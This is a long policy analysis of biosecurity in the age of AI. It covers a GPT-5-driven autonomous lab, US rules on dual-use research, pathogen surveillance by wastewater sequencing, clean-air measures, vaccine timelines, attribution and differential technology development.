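OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports a total of more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. Smith, Wong and colleagues report the same total in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, but count 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates in the six rounds. The cost fell 40%, from $698 per gram, the best previously published result, to $422, and the yield per litre rose 27%. Michael Jewett, whose Stanford laboratory had set the earlier record, told Scientific American that it was "a pretty big deal".

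People still did much of the work. Reshma Shetty, Ginkgo's co-founder, told R&D World that humans chose the problem and set the limits of the search. Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' instructions, prepared the ingredients, loaded and unloaded the machines, and retested promising mixtures by hand. They also improved the DNA and the cell extract halfway through. The biggest jump in performance came in the next round, when GPT-5 also gained internet access and a copy of the paper whose result it was meant to beat, so nobody can say how much of the gain was due to the model. The result may not transfer easily to other proteins. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the best mixtures on 12 others, it made only six in quantities visible on a standard test.

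This experiment was not dangerous, but it shows why project-by-project review will become harder. A committee that spent an hour on each of the 36,000 mixtures would need about 18 years of full-time work. It would instead have to approve limits in advance, such as which organisms, genes and volumes the system may use. Ginkgo's validation software already applied practical limits in a similar way. A laboratory could add biological limits, so that the robots would not run anything outside what the committee had approved.

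Such software would need testing by people trying to get past it. Two of the 480 plates had basic design errors that Ginkgo's checks missed. In one, GPT-5 made a unit conversion error, and every well contained only two sugars. That wasted a plate, but a similar error with a pathogen could expose someone to it.

In a remote laboratory, people are also less likely than in an ordinary one to notice something odd about an experiment and ask about it, because the customer may never visit and the technician who loads the machine may see only labelled tubes. It would be sensible for these laboratories to verify customers as careful DNA suppliers do, record whether each instruction came from a person or a model, and give an on-site biosafety officer the power to stop a run. The officer would need to know the purpose of the work, which some customers will want to keep secret.

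### American rules since May 2025

On May 5, 2025, an executive order suspended federally funded research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work. It also told officials to revise or replace the 2024 policy on dual-use research and enhanced pandemic pathogens. The replacement, the U.S. Government policy of July 20, 2026, also supersedes rules from 2012, 2014 and 2017. It bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of these outcomes:

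- making an agent more harmful;
- disrupting immunity or the effectiveness of a vaccine;
- making the agent resistant to treatment or harder to detect;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making a population more susceptible to it;
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

Scientists must state in writing whether a proposal meets this definition. If it might, a panel of at least five experts at their institution weighs the risks and benefits with them. A single independent national body then reviews any such project that an agency is considering funding, and should make its recommendation within 90 days. The body can also audit up to a quarter of the proposals that scientists have declared to be outside the definition. A scientist whose project unexpectedly meets the definition must stop and report it within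 24 hours. Scientists or institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

The new system is not fully working yet. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept flagged projects on hold until the agency issued its own guidance, which was due in mid-November. NIH does not seem to have published the guidance, so some projects have been waiting for about 19 months. Institutions have until mid-January to set up their panels.

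The policy mostly does not restrict AI. Its ban covers using a model to design a new biological agent only if the proposal includes plans to make the agent or the work involves a country or institution "of concern". There is a good reason for this, since most designs fail and a computer file can't infect anyone. But *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* points out that models can increasingly predict which hosts a virus could infect, which used to require animal experiments. Part of the dangerous knowledge could therefore exist before any laboratory review begins. A White House group will monitor the issue, but for now more of the work of preventing misuse falls to AI developers and DNA suppliers.

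Privately funded research is a larger gap in oversight. According to *Grand challenge in biosafety and biosecurity*, government now pays for less than half of life-science research, and a pharmaceutical company funded the construction of horsepox, a relative of smallpox. Under the July policy, institutions that receive federal funds must also report risky projects paid for by others. The government only encourages entirely private laboratories to follow equivalent procedures, and requiring them to do so would take a law.

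A second reform would broaden everyday biosafety rules. In August NIH proposed replacing its guidelines on genetic modification with a policy covering nearly all laboratory research on biological hazards to people, including unmodified pathogens. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would apply the policy to all such research at any institution with NIH funding, whoever funds the work. The policy would also cover research that an institution sponsors elsewhere, which should help with remote laboratories. Comments closed on October 19, and the policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version.

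### Should review start from a list or from the likely consequences?

The 2012 policy covered seven kinds of risky experiment, but only on 15 named pathogens and toxins. Laboratories can check such a list quickly and all get the same answer, but a newly designed organism may not have a name to look up.

Suppose a laboratory uses AI to redesign a virus that infects bacteria so that it also kills a second strain of E. coli. The virus can't infect people.

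| Basis for review | Question | Answer for this virus | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | Is the organism on the list? | No | No extra review |
| Function | Does the work change the organism in one of the seven ways? | Yes, it can infect a new host | Extra review |
| Expected consequence | Could the result seriously harm society? | Almost certainly not | No extra review, once someone has explained why |

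Under a list-based rule, this harmless project would rightly be cleared, but so would a dangerous design that nobody had listed. Under a rule based on function alone, the project would go to a national review body. The July policy considers both function and consequences, so the laboratory could go ahead after recording its reasoning.

Judging consequences is difficult, though. Most of the AI-designed virus genomes that the Stanford and Arc Institute team built did not work. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, argues in *Academics, it's so simple. Do no harm* that nobody could have predicted this. If experts can't tell whether a genome will work, they will often disagree about what it might do. The July policy's test is whether a bad outcome has a "non-trivial likelihood", which two committees could easily interpret differently. Even some supporters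 of tighter rules fear that the vague wording will cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

In *Dual-Use Virology Research in the Age of AI* (*Nature*, 2026), Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey propose revising policies on dual-use research to reflect new risks from AI and other recent technology, while recognising the wider benefits of genetically modifying viruses, according to Homeland Security Newswire. The principle is reasonable, but a committee still needs to know which experiments to stop. *Virologist Opinions*, based on interviews with virologists, warns that badly designed rules could limit the benefits of AI without reducing the danger much.

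Keeping a short list as well would be better. Work on anything listed would get extra review automatically, and other work would get it if its likely function and consequences were worrying. Lists that include close relatives still catch some new designs. Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* reports that the AI-designed viruses were more than 90% similar to known ones. The national review body could publish anonymised decisions, without sensitive details, to give committees examples to follow.

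NIH's draft biosafety policy should change for the same reason. It would let one committee member approve certain lower-risk work for the whole committee. According to NIH's comparison (2026), this work includes research on toxin proteins that are not select agents. A newly designed toxin would probably not be on the select agent list, however poisonous it was. One member should be able to approve toxin research only when scientists already know the toxin is low-risk.

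### Do the rules slow useful research too much?

Infectious disease experts told Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) that the July restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The American Society for Microbiology gave a similar warning, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*. The U.S. Government replies that it does not intend to impede basic or applied research, and the policy allows vaccine and drug development.

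In *Headwinds and harm*, Wain-Hobson defends the restrictions by separating natural pathogens, which scientists must study, from those they have made more dangerous, and challenges critics to name a single diagnostic, drug or vaccine that came from work on the second group. The challenge is fair, but the new definition may reach further than the paper suggests. Drug developers often grow a virus in the presence of a new antiviral to see how easily it becomes resistant. That could meet the third outcome on the list, and whether it needs national review would depend on how a panel judged the consequences.

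Accidents are the main argument on the other side, and they have happened in several countries with well-funded laboratories.

| Accident | What happened | Known or likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Sverdlovsk, Soviet Union, 1979 | Anthrax from a military plant killed at least 66 people | A missing air filter |
| Beijing, 2004 | SARS spread from laboratory workers, with nine cases and one death | Virus that staff had not fully inactivated |
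| Pirbright, Britain, 2007 | Foot-and-mouth disease reached nearby farms | Leaking drains |
| Atlanta, United States, 2014 | Dozens of government staff were potentially exposed to live anthrax | Bacteria that staff had not fully killed |
| Lanzhou, China, 2019 | More than 10,000 people were infected with brucellosis bacteria from a vaccine factory | Expired disinfectant |

Nobody knows how often such accidents happen, because many laboratories don't have to make them public. An article in the *BMJ* this year found that leaks are not uncommon, according to Homeland Security Newswire. NIH's draft would improve the American evidence by requiring institutions to post every incident report on a public website, including reports of minor incidents. At present, people have to file freedom of information requests to see the reports that NIH receives. Publication might discourage staff from admitting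 mistakes, so institutions would have to protect those who report them.

All the accidents in the table came from ordinary failures of maintenance and procedure, not from experiments to make a pathogen more dangerous, so a funding ban would not have prevented them. Better drains, and tests to confirm that the pathogen in a sample is dead before the sample leaves containment, would have done more. Such measures rarely delay research much, and they deserve funding whatever happens with AI.

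The same accidents are still a good reason to restrict the most dangerous experiments. If skilled staff sometimes fail to kill the pathogen in a sample, they will sometimes fail with an enhanced virus too, and that mistake could start a pandemic. Restrictions may affect fairly few projects, since the 2014 funding pause stopped only 21. Banning the few that could cause a pandemic therefore seems worth the lost research.

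Leaving other projects on hold because the government has not finished its guidance is much harder to justify. The policy already allows a 30-day review for emergencies and urgent national security work. Agencies could review projects on vaccines and treatments just as quickly, and hire enough reviewers to meet the 90-day target for the rest. Reviewers who miss the deadline could at least be required to explain the delay in writing and set a new date, though approving the project automatically would be a mistake.

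## What would detect and contain an engineered outbreak?

Laboratory rules and DNA screening make an engineered outbreak less likely, but an attacker or an accident could still cause one. Someone would then have to notice the outbreak, keep people from catching the pathogen, and find a vaccine or treatment.

### Noticing a new pathogen

Doctors usually discover an outbreak when enough people turn up with similar symptoms. This took too long in the United States in early 2020, because the first COVID-19 patients looked like flu patients at the height of the flu season. An engineered pathogen could be even harder to notice if its symptoms were mild or slow to appear.

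The federal government set up BioWatch in 2003 to detect airborne attacks, and it now has about 600 air samplers in more than 30 places. However, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, that results take 12 to 36 hours and that the tests detect only known agents.

Sewage can give an earlier warning because people shed viruses into it whether or not they feel ill. One sample from a treatment plant can cover hundreds of thousands of people. During the pandemic, the coronavirus appeared in wastewater four to seven days before cases surged. Most American programmes test wastewater with PCR, which copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to detect. PCR is cheap and sensitive, but testers must know in advance which sequence to look for.

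Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample. A laboratory extracts the DNA and RNA and breaks them into short fragments, and a machine reads up to about a billion of these. Software then compares the fragments with known genomes. It can flag a rare virus, a familiar virus with a foreign gene, or an unknown sequence that becomes more common every week. Kevin Esvelt argues in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) that exponential growth would reveal any pandemic pathogen, even one that doctors had missed. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, now part of SecureBio, is particularly worried about a "stealth" virus, such as a faster-spreading HIV.

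CASPER, a network of American laboratories, has published the largest public collection of untargeted wastewater sequencing data. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) reports that the network covers 27 sites in nine states, with 13 million people. That is about 4% of the US population. Estimates of coverage for the main federal programme, which mostly uses PCR, range from 42% to 47%.

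In September 2025 the network found measles in sewage from Cook County, Illinois (Poretsky, *Detection of a Single Measles Infection Using Untargeted Ultra-Deep Metagenomic Sequencing*). The virus apparently came from one child among more than a million people, and the child had fallen ill only two days before workers collected the sample, according to the infectious disease news service CIDRAP. SecureBio (2026) acknowledges that this detection doesn't tell us how many cases the network misses. By March the network had detected measles 21 times. Its fastest warning came seven days after the sample was collected, and SecureBio thinks five days is possible, or three with a lot more money. AI models now do the first check of suspicious fragments, which has cut the work for human reviewers by about 80%.

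### What does an earlier alarm cost?

A virus that few people have caught is rare in sewage, so a sequencing machine has to read more genetic fragments to find it. In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues used data from three American studies to estimate the yearly cost of monitoring one site. They assumed an alarm would require 100 fragments from the virus.

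| Type of virus and method | Alarm after 1% of people have caught it | Alarm after 0.01% have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Like norovirus, a stomach virus; untargeted sequencing | $52,000 to $141,000 | $141,000 to $5.9 million |
| Like the COVID-19 virus; untargeted sequencing | $144,000 to $11.8 million | $2 million to over $1 billion |
| Like the COVID-19 virus; probes that pick out known respiratory viruses | $69,000 to $101,000 | $69,000 to $287,000 |

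The ranges are so wide partly because sewers and laboratory methods differ. Probes are cost-effective for detecting the viruses they target, but they may make it harder to find anything else. Sequencing has also become much cheaper. The Nucleic Acid Observatory put the price at under $1,000 per billion pairs of fragments, an eighth of its estimate two years earlier.

Federal money supported about 1,500 monitoring sites at its peak. Using the lowest estimates for a virus like the one that causes COVID-19, untargeted sequencing at all of them would cost about $216 million a year for an alarm at 1%, or $3 billion at 0.01%. A first warning needs far fewer sites. Thirty in big cities and airports would cost about $60 million a year for an alarm at 0.01%, and PCR tests could then map where the virus had spread. Esvelt proposed a similar division of work in 2022, with untargeted sequencing at travel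 hubs. He put the cost at under $1 billion a year for all 328 US ports of entry, or as little as tens of millions for a basic global network.

Nasal swabs may be better than wastewater for finding respiratory viruses. SecureBio had collected more than 16,000 swabs in Boston by March. Its *Investigating the Sensitivity of Pooled Swab Sampling for Pathogen Early Detection* suggests that pooled swabs could be 10 to 100 times as sensitive as wastewater. But when SecureBio simulated two programmes costing about $1 million a year each, swabs were only about twice as sensitive. It warns that many of the simulator's inputs are very rough.

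*U.S. Genomic Surveillance* (Adalja, Cicero and colleagues, 2026) describes other American programmes and pilots that sample hospital air, donated blood and aircraft toilets. Aircraft wastewater looks especially promising because human viruses make up a larger share of its genetic material than they do in city sewage, and because it could reveal a virus arriving from abroad.

### How many infections does a week's warning avoid?

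Suppose a new virus is spreading in a city of one million people, and the number of people who have caught it doubles every three days, as SecureBio assumes for the original coronavirus. That number grows about fivefold each week (2^(7/3) ≈ 5).

If 10,000 people have caught the virus when workers collect the sample that reveals it, and the result takes a week, about 50,400 will have caught it by the time anyone can respond. Detecting it a week earlier would avoid about 40,400 of those infections, or 80%. If the response then made the outbreak shrink, there would also be about one-fifth as many later infections.

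For other viruses, the share avoided is 1 − 2^(−w/d), where w is the number of days gained and d is the doubling time in days.

| Doubling time | Growth in a week | Infections avoided by responding a week earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 11.3-fold | 91% |
| 3 days | 5.0-fold | 80% |
| 7 days | 2.0-fold | 50% |
| 30 days | 1.2-fold | 15% |

A week's delay matters little for the slowest virus, but it could spread for years if nobody was looking for it. For the virus that doubles every three days, triggering the alarm when 0.01% of the population is infected, rather than 1%, gains about 20 days. Cutting laboratory time from seven days to three gains another four.

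Detecting an outbreak helps only if someone acts on the warning. The United States and South Korea both detected their first COVID-19 case on January 20, 2020. South Korea quickly authorised private laboratories to test, and its government reported about 20,000 tests a day by mid-February. American regulators did not let hospital and university laboratories use their own tests on patients until late February, even though the only authorised test was giving invalid results. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues conclude that the two countries had the same technology but different institutions.

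### Masks, clean air and ultraviolet light

Testing and contact tracing may be too slow for some viruses. Esvelt says people often pass on flu about two and a half days after catching it, and he would rather prevent them from being exposed.

A respirator is a mask that seals against the face and filters the air the wearer breathes. An N95 respirator removes at least 95% of test particles, but air can leak in around a poor seal. A powered respirator uses a fan to push filtered air into the mask, so most leaks flow outwards. Esvelt estimates that someone in a small room with a measles patient might be exposed to as many as 10,000 infectious units of virus, and that a powered respirator in perfect condition would cut this to between one and six. That is excellent protection, but perhaps not enough against measles.

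People also take masks off to eat, talk or rest, which is one reason hospital trials comparing respirators with surgical masks have had mixed results. Esvelt therefore wants respirators that are comfortable, leave the face visible and still work when worn badly. By 2022, nobody had developed an affordable one that met all the requirements. About 10% of Americans, or 34 million people, would need one to keep food, water, power, policing and healthcare going.

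Clean indoor air protects people without masks, and it works before anyone has noticed an outbreak. If the air in a room is well mixed, the concentration of virus in it is roughly:

C = E/(V × k)

Here E is the amount of virus that people breathe out per hour, V is the volume of the room, and k is the number of times per hour that ventilation, filters or lamps clean that volume of air. Raising k from 2 to 8 would cut the concentration to a quarter, which is consistent with Vitalik Buterin's guess that cleaner air could reduce transmission fourfold. Cleaner air does less to prevent infections caught at close range. Aircraft achieve more than 20 air changes an hour, but matching that in every school and office would be expensive and often noisy.

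Far-UVC lamps might do it more cheaply. They give off ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 200 to 230 nanometres, which kills viruses and bacteria. Proteins in the outer layer of skin and in tears absorb this light before it reaches the living cells underneath. A dose of 1 to 2 millijoules per square centimetre kills about 90% of exposed pathogens.

An American body that sets workplace limits allows 478 mJ/cm² a day on the skin. Spread over eight hours, that is about 1 mJ/cm² a minute, enough to kill 90% of exposed pathogens every one to two minutes. In the formula above, k would be roughly 70 to 140. Disinfection would be slower in a real room, because light weakens with distance, furniture casts shadows, and the limits for eyes are stricter.

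The safety evidence that Esvelt reviewed in 2022 was encouraging but limited. Hairless mice prone to skin cancer showed no effects after 66 weeks of exposure to 396 mJ/cm² on five days a week, and a dose of 18,000 mJ/cm² only slightly bronzed human skin. Neither result can rule out harm to people from decades of daily exposure. High levels of this light can also create ozone, which irritates the lungs. It would make sense to install the lamps in hospitals and airports first, monitor ozone, and compare illness rates with and without the lamps.

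Clean air would also reduce ordinary illness. Esvelt cites an estimate that common infectious diseases cost the US economy about $300 billion in 2017. Preventing a tenth of that would save $30 billion a year, which could justify much of the investment even without an attack.

### Can a vaccine arrive in 100 days?

After COVID-19, the US government and the G7 set a goal of producing a vaccine within 100 days of sequencing a new pandemic virus. Nobody appears to have achieved this yet. The COVID-19 vaccines were the fastest ever developed, and testing took up most of the development time.

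| Step | Days after China shared the virus's genome on January 10, 2020 |
|---|---|
| Moderna settles its vaccine design | 3 |
| First volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine | 66 |
| Moderna and Pfizer begin final-stage trials | 199 |
| Britain authorises Pfizer's vaccine | 327 |

An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only three days. Such an AI could help much more with a virus such as HIV, for which scientists have spent decades looking for an effective vaccine. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also recommends using AI to find new treatments, sift through research and decide which approaches to test first.

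But AI can't make a volunteer's immune system respond sooner. Researchers also have to wait for enough people in a trial to catch the disease before they can compare the vaccinated with the unvaccinated, though a fast epidemic shortens this wait. Factories then have to make and check hundreds of millions of doses, and health services have to deliver them.

Better preparation could save more time than faster design. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want major hospitals to keep trial teams ready, with contracts agreed in advance. They also want a federal authority to run trials in an emergency. Esvelt suggests combining the early stages of testing and immediately offering the vaccine to people around each known case. Yet even if Moderna and Pfizer had begun their final trials as soon as the first volunteer was vaccinated, and every other step had taken as long as it did, authorisation would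 have come on about day 194.

The United States has meanwhile cut back its support for mRNA, the technology behind both vaccines. In August 2025 the health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million.

Even 100 days may be too long. Esvelt notes that the Omicron variant infected a quarter of the US population and perhaps half of Europe's within about 100 days of its discovery in November 2021. Vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against whole families of viruses could be stockpiled before an outbreak, but a skilled attacker might be able to design around them. Vaccines will still save many lives in a long pandemic.

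### Finding out who did it

Attribution means working out whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate, and who was responsible. It can take years. The FBI took until 2008 to name a suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters, and scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19.

Software can learn to recognise a laboratory's habits, such as which genetic parts it uses and how it joins them. In a 2020 competition, one system identified the right laboratory for 81.9% of engineered plasmids, small loops of DNA that biologists use as tools. Tracing a dangerous virus this way would be much harder, because the laboratories that handle the worst pathogens are largely missing from the public data. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues think a reliable system would need 10 to 100 times as much data. They also warn that AI might eventually help attackers disguise their work.

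Police and health officials may also compete for the same samples. Police want to preserve them as evidence, while health officials want to share them widely so that others can develop tests and treatments. The United Nations has a mechanism for investigating alleged biological attacks but has never used it to investigate one.

### Where three plans disagree

Esvelt, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense and the Belfer Center have each published a plan for biological defence. The Commission's July 2026 document adds AI to a 2021 list of 15 priority technologies, which already included better protective equipment and ways to stop transmission inside buildings.

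| Topic | Esvelt, 2022 | Bipartisan Commission, July 2026 | Belfer Center, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Prevent nearly all infections | Use AI to strengthen a national technology programme | Limit the damage so that attacks seem less worthwhile |
| Detection | Untargeted sequencing at travel hubs | AI that looks for anomalies in human, animal, plant and environmental data | Untargeted sequencing at all US monitoring sites within five years |
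| Vaccines and drugs | Useful but unreliable | AI-assisted discovery | Prototype vaccines and faster trials |
| Deterrence | Does not work on people who want mass death | Better forensics and traceable AI designs | The purpose of the whole plan |

Esvelt and the Belfer plan differ most on which defences to rely on. Esvelt criticises an earlier US pandemic plan for devoting more than two-thirds of its money to medicine, and puts protective equipment and germicidal light at the centre of defence. The Belfer plan also includes protective equipment, but focuses much more on monitoring, trials and manufacturing. Esvelt's priorities seem better for the first few months of a fast outbreak, when there may be no vaccine to manufacture.

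The Belfer plan also aims to discourage attackers through strong defences and attribution. That could work on a government that fears retaliation, but probably not on a cult that wants to kill as many people as possible. The same defences would still reduce deaths, so most of the plan is worth carrying out even if it deters no one.

Esvelt also proposes a treaty against experiments that identify viruses capable of causing a pandemic, to delay the threat. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues support global safeguards but doubt they will work. The Commission treats testing AI models for biological risks as a defensive technology and says the United States has badly underinvested in it.

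The Belfer plan's five-year deadline for untargeted sequencing looks slow, given how quickly AI capabilities spread. Equipping the busiest airports first would provide some warning much sooner.

### Who would pay for these systems and run them?

The United States is reducing its monitoring just as the technology improves. According to Adalja and colleagues, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) spent about $360 million a year on genomic surveillance from fiscal year 2020 to 2025, mostly from emergency funds. It received $155 million for 2026, and the White House requested $70 million for 2027. Adalja and colleagues want the government to restore the earlier budget and write a national strategy.

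State and local health departments have lost money too. In 2025 the federal health department withdrew $11.4 billion from them, including $8.9 billion in grants for laboratories and outbreak detection. A court ordered it to restore those grants while a lawsuit continues, but only in 23 states and Washington, D.C. Some health departments lost the staff who monitor respiratory viruses or respond to outbreaks.

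The White House has also lost much of its expertise in biosecurity, and no single federal authority oversees the procedures for responding to a biological attack. The United States has left the World Health Organization and withdrawn health staff abroad who helped it learn of outbreaks early. Cuts like these are hard to reverse quickly because rebuilding experienced teams and their contacts takes much longer than restoring a budget.

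Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want private companies to build and run the monitoring system while the government sets the standards and pays. They point out that federal purchasing lags years behind the technology, and that a federal centre set up to combine agencies' data has failed to do so since 2007. A dedicated trust fund would pay for five- to ten-year contracts, so companies could hire staff and buy equipment without depending on each year's budget.

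This arrangement makes sense for sequencing and analysis, but a company can't close a school or order the release of emergency supplies. Someone in government has to receive the warning and know what to do with it. Adalja and colleagues found that some programmes have no connection to local health officials, and that results from airport screening do not always reach the nearest city. Paying companies to sequence more sewage would achieve little if health departments had nobody left to respond.

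Untargeted sequencing can pick up human DNA, so towns that fear surveillance might refuse to take part without privacy protections. The Belfer plan would require laboratories to remove human sequences from the data and would bar police, immigration officers, employers and insurers from using the results unless a law explicitly allowed it.

Britain uses a national security fund to pay for a wastewater project to detect new pathogens, according to its health security agency (UKHSA, 2025). CASPER, by contrast, relies heavily on charities and universities, and SecureBio was still looking for donors in March to help it deliver results faster. Open Philanthropy paid $3 million for a year of one of its largest expansions, about 4% of the reduced federal request.

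## Which biotechnology should be hurried, and which needs a moratorium first?

Governments with little money for biological defence have to choose which projects to speed up. Some would protect people whether or not AI development stops. Others, such as raising human intelligence through genetics, would come too late to help with AI unless a moratorium delayed AI development for decades.

### Protective technology first

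Differential technology development means trying to change the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea when writing about advanced AI. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, suggest delaying technologies that increase risk and advancing three kinds that reduce it:

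- Safety technologies change the risky technology itself, like the codes that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon.
- Defensive technologies reduce the harm without changing its source, like seat belts or vaccines.
- Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk.

Scientists have proposed vaccines that would spread by themselves among wild animals and stop diseases before they reached people. These vaccines would rely on a virus engineered to spread, which is hazardous, so a vaccine that doesn't use a virus for delivery would be a safer substitute.

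Anders Sandberg, a co-author of that paper, looked at past attempts to ban technologies. In *Differential Technology Development*, he explains that bans work best when a technology needs large, visible equipment, few people want it, and one body can enforce the decision. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in hidden places. Frontier AI training needs larger, more visible equipment than most biotechnology does, but demand for it is enormous.

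Protective technology has a political advantage over a ban because a useful defence may need only one willing funder, while a single dissenter can defeat a ban on a dangerous experiment. Slowing the dangerous technology can still help. In the model in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), delay gives society time to learn how harmful a technology is and to reduce the harm before wider use makes that harder.

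It is hard to predict which technologies will be protective. Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, and American engineers then used it to design a stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger comes from a technology's defining feature, as in experiments that make a virus more transmissible.

### Defensive acceleration

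Vitalik Buterin gave the idea a new name, d/acc, in *My techno-optimism* (2023). The "d" stands for defensive, but also for decentralised and democratic. Buterin wants defences that people can use without giving a government or company more power. Examples include clean indoor air and vaccines that local laboratories can make from open instructions.

AI safety researchers objected that superintelligence might arrive before anyone could build all this. Buterin found this the most compelling criticism of the essay. The sequel, *d/acc* (2025), therefore proposes a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed an approval every week. Buterin calls this a stopgap, because within five years a laptop will probably be able to do what only a supercomputer can do today.

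Even Buterin, a leading advocate of accelerating defence, therefore wants the ability to pause AI. But his version would be unusually blunt. Each approval would cover every chip or none, so a pause could not exempt the chips that hospitals and drug companies use.

Richard Moulange, who works on biosecurity at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants to turn the slogan into a plan. Moulange (2025), in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, sets out three steps:

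1. Choose an area that matters for national security, such as biological defence.
2. Within it, develop the technologies that favour defenders faster than the rest.
3. Make sure that defenders actually get the technology and benefit from it.

The second step is difficult in biology because attackers have several advantages. Pathogens copy themselves, while factories have to make every dose of vaccine. An attacker can choose among more than 1,500 pathogens known to infect people and keep trying after a failure. Defenders have more money and can work openly, but Moulange doesn't think that is enough. A tool that helps both sides equally, such as AI protein design, therefore won't make people safer by itself. Moulange would give priority to tools that help defenders much more than attackers, such as software that recognises engineered organisms.

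Developers often neglect the third step. A research team may announce that its AI model will speed up vaccine development without asking any vaccine developers whether they need it. Moulange wants vaccine developers to try early versions, and wants randomised trials that measure how much AI helps defenders, like the trial Active Site ran with novices.

A working technology can also fail to reach people because nobody has a commercial reason to finish it. GlaxoSmithKline spent 24 years on a tuberculosis vaccine, then essentially shelved it in favour of a shingles vaccine that used the same technology.

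### A test for biotechnology projects

A funder could use four questions to decide whether to hurry a project:

1. **Whom would it protect?** The best projects protect nearly everyone, against natural outbreaks as well as attacks.
2. **How easily could someone turn it to harm?** Jason Matheny, who runs RAND, asks how long a rival state would need to weaponise a technology after learning of it, and how long a well-funded terrorist group would need.
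3. **How long would it take?** *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) finds that new technologies have historically followed scientific discoveries by about 20 years. Projects that still need a discovery will probably be late.
4. **Is AI or laboratory work the bottleneck?** If design is the slow step, better AI will speed up the project anyway. If trials or factories are slow, public money can help more.

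The second question should count most. A project that would be easy to misuse should wait or proceed under tight controls, even if it does well on the other three questions.

This section's two examples are a vaccine against many kinds of flu and a general AI tool that designs DNA to perform any function the user chooses. The answers draw mainly on Moulange's March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours.

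| Question | Broad flu vaccine | General DNA design tool |
|---|---|---|
| Whom would it protect? | Anyone vaccinated, from seasonal and engineered flu | Nobody directly |
| How easily could someone turn it to harm? | With difficulty | Easily, by asking for a harmful function |
| How long would it take? | Years, but similar vaccines are already in human trials | Unknown, since only rough prototypes exist |
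| What is the bottleneck? | Trials and manufacturing | AI and biological data |
| Decision | Hurry | Don't subsidise, and control access |

The vaccine would probably protect less well against any one strain than a vaccine made for that strain, but it could keep soldiers and food workers on the job while scientists developed a better match. Similarly, governments have used stockpiled smallpox vaccine against mpox, a related virus. An attacker might switch to one of the about 25 other virus families that infect people, but would then have to give up flu.

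Moulange would first develop narrower vaccine-design tools as far as possible. Refusing to subsidise the general tool probably wouldn't stop it from being built, because a tool that could design cures would be worth a lot of money. Access to it would also be hard to control, since more than half of the highest-risk biological tools in an index by Moulange's think tank and RAND were fully open.

A narrow tool can pass the test even if the general one fails. For example, DNA suppliers could screen orders by privately running software that predicts what a sequence does, without giving customers a way to design anything.

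Drugs that work against many viruses do well on the first question but badly on the third. Moulange calls a British government programme to develop them a long shot that might take 10 to 15 years. The programme deserves funding, but a government shouldn't rely on the drugs being ready in time.

### What would stopping AI cost in medicine?

A moratorium could delay treatments that would save lives. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years, and he feels the urgency personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But he sells AI, and the results so far support only part of his forecast.

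AI has shortened the search for new drugs. Insilico Medicine used it to develop rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* reports that the work before human trials took about 18 months instead of the typical four to five years. Heffernan reports in *AI is finding drugs faster* that, in a 71-patient trial, people who took 60 milligrams a day gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20.

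Human trials take much longer. Rentosertib entered them in 2021, and its final-stage trial of 320 patients should run until the end of 2029, according to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026). By then, testing in people will have taken about eight years, more than twice the time that AI saved.

AI-discovered drugs do better than other drugs in the first phase of trials, but it is unclear whether they do better in the second. The table uses the historical comparison in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*.

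| Trial phase | Main question | Success rate for AI-discovered drugs | Historical success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Is the drug safe, and at what dose? | 80–90% | 40–65% |
| Phase 2 | Does it seem to work in patients? | About 40% | About 40% |

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains the difference. Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, which AI is good at designing. Phase 2 tests whether the biological idea behind the drug was right, and AI has not yet greatly improved predictions of that. Even the phase 1 advantage is uncertain, because it rests on only 24 drugs and because AI companies have mostly worked on well-understood biology. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives more recent and more encouraging figures, with 45% of phase 2 drugs from AI-focused companies advancing, compared with 29% across the industry, but these data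 are also limited.

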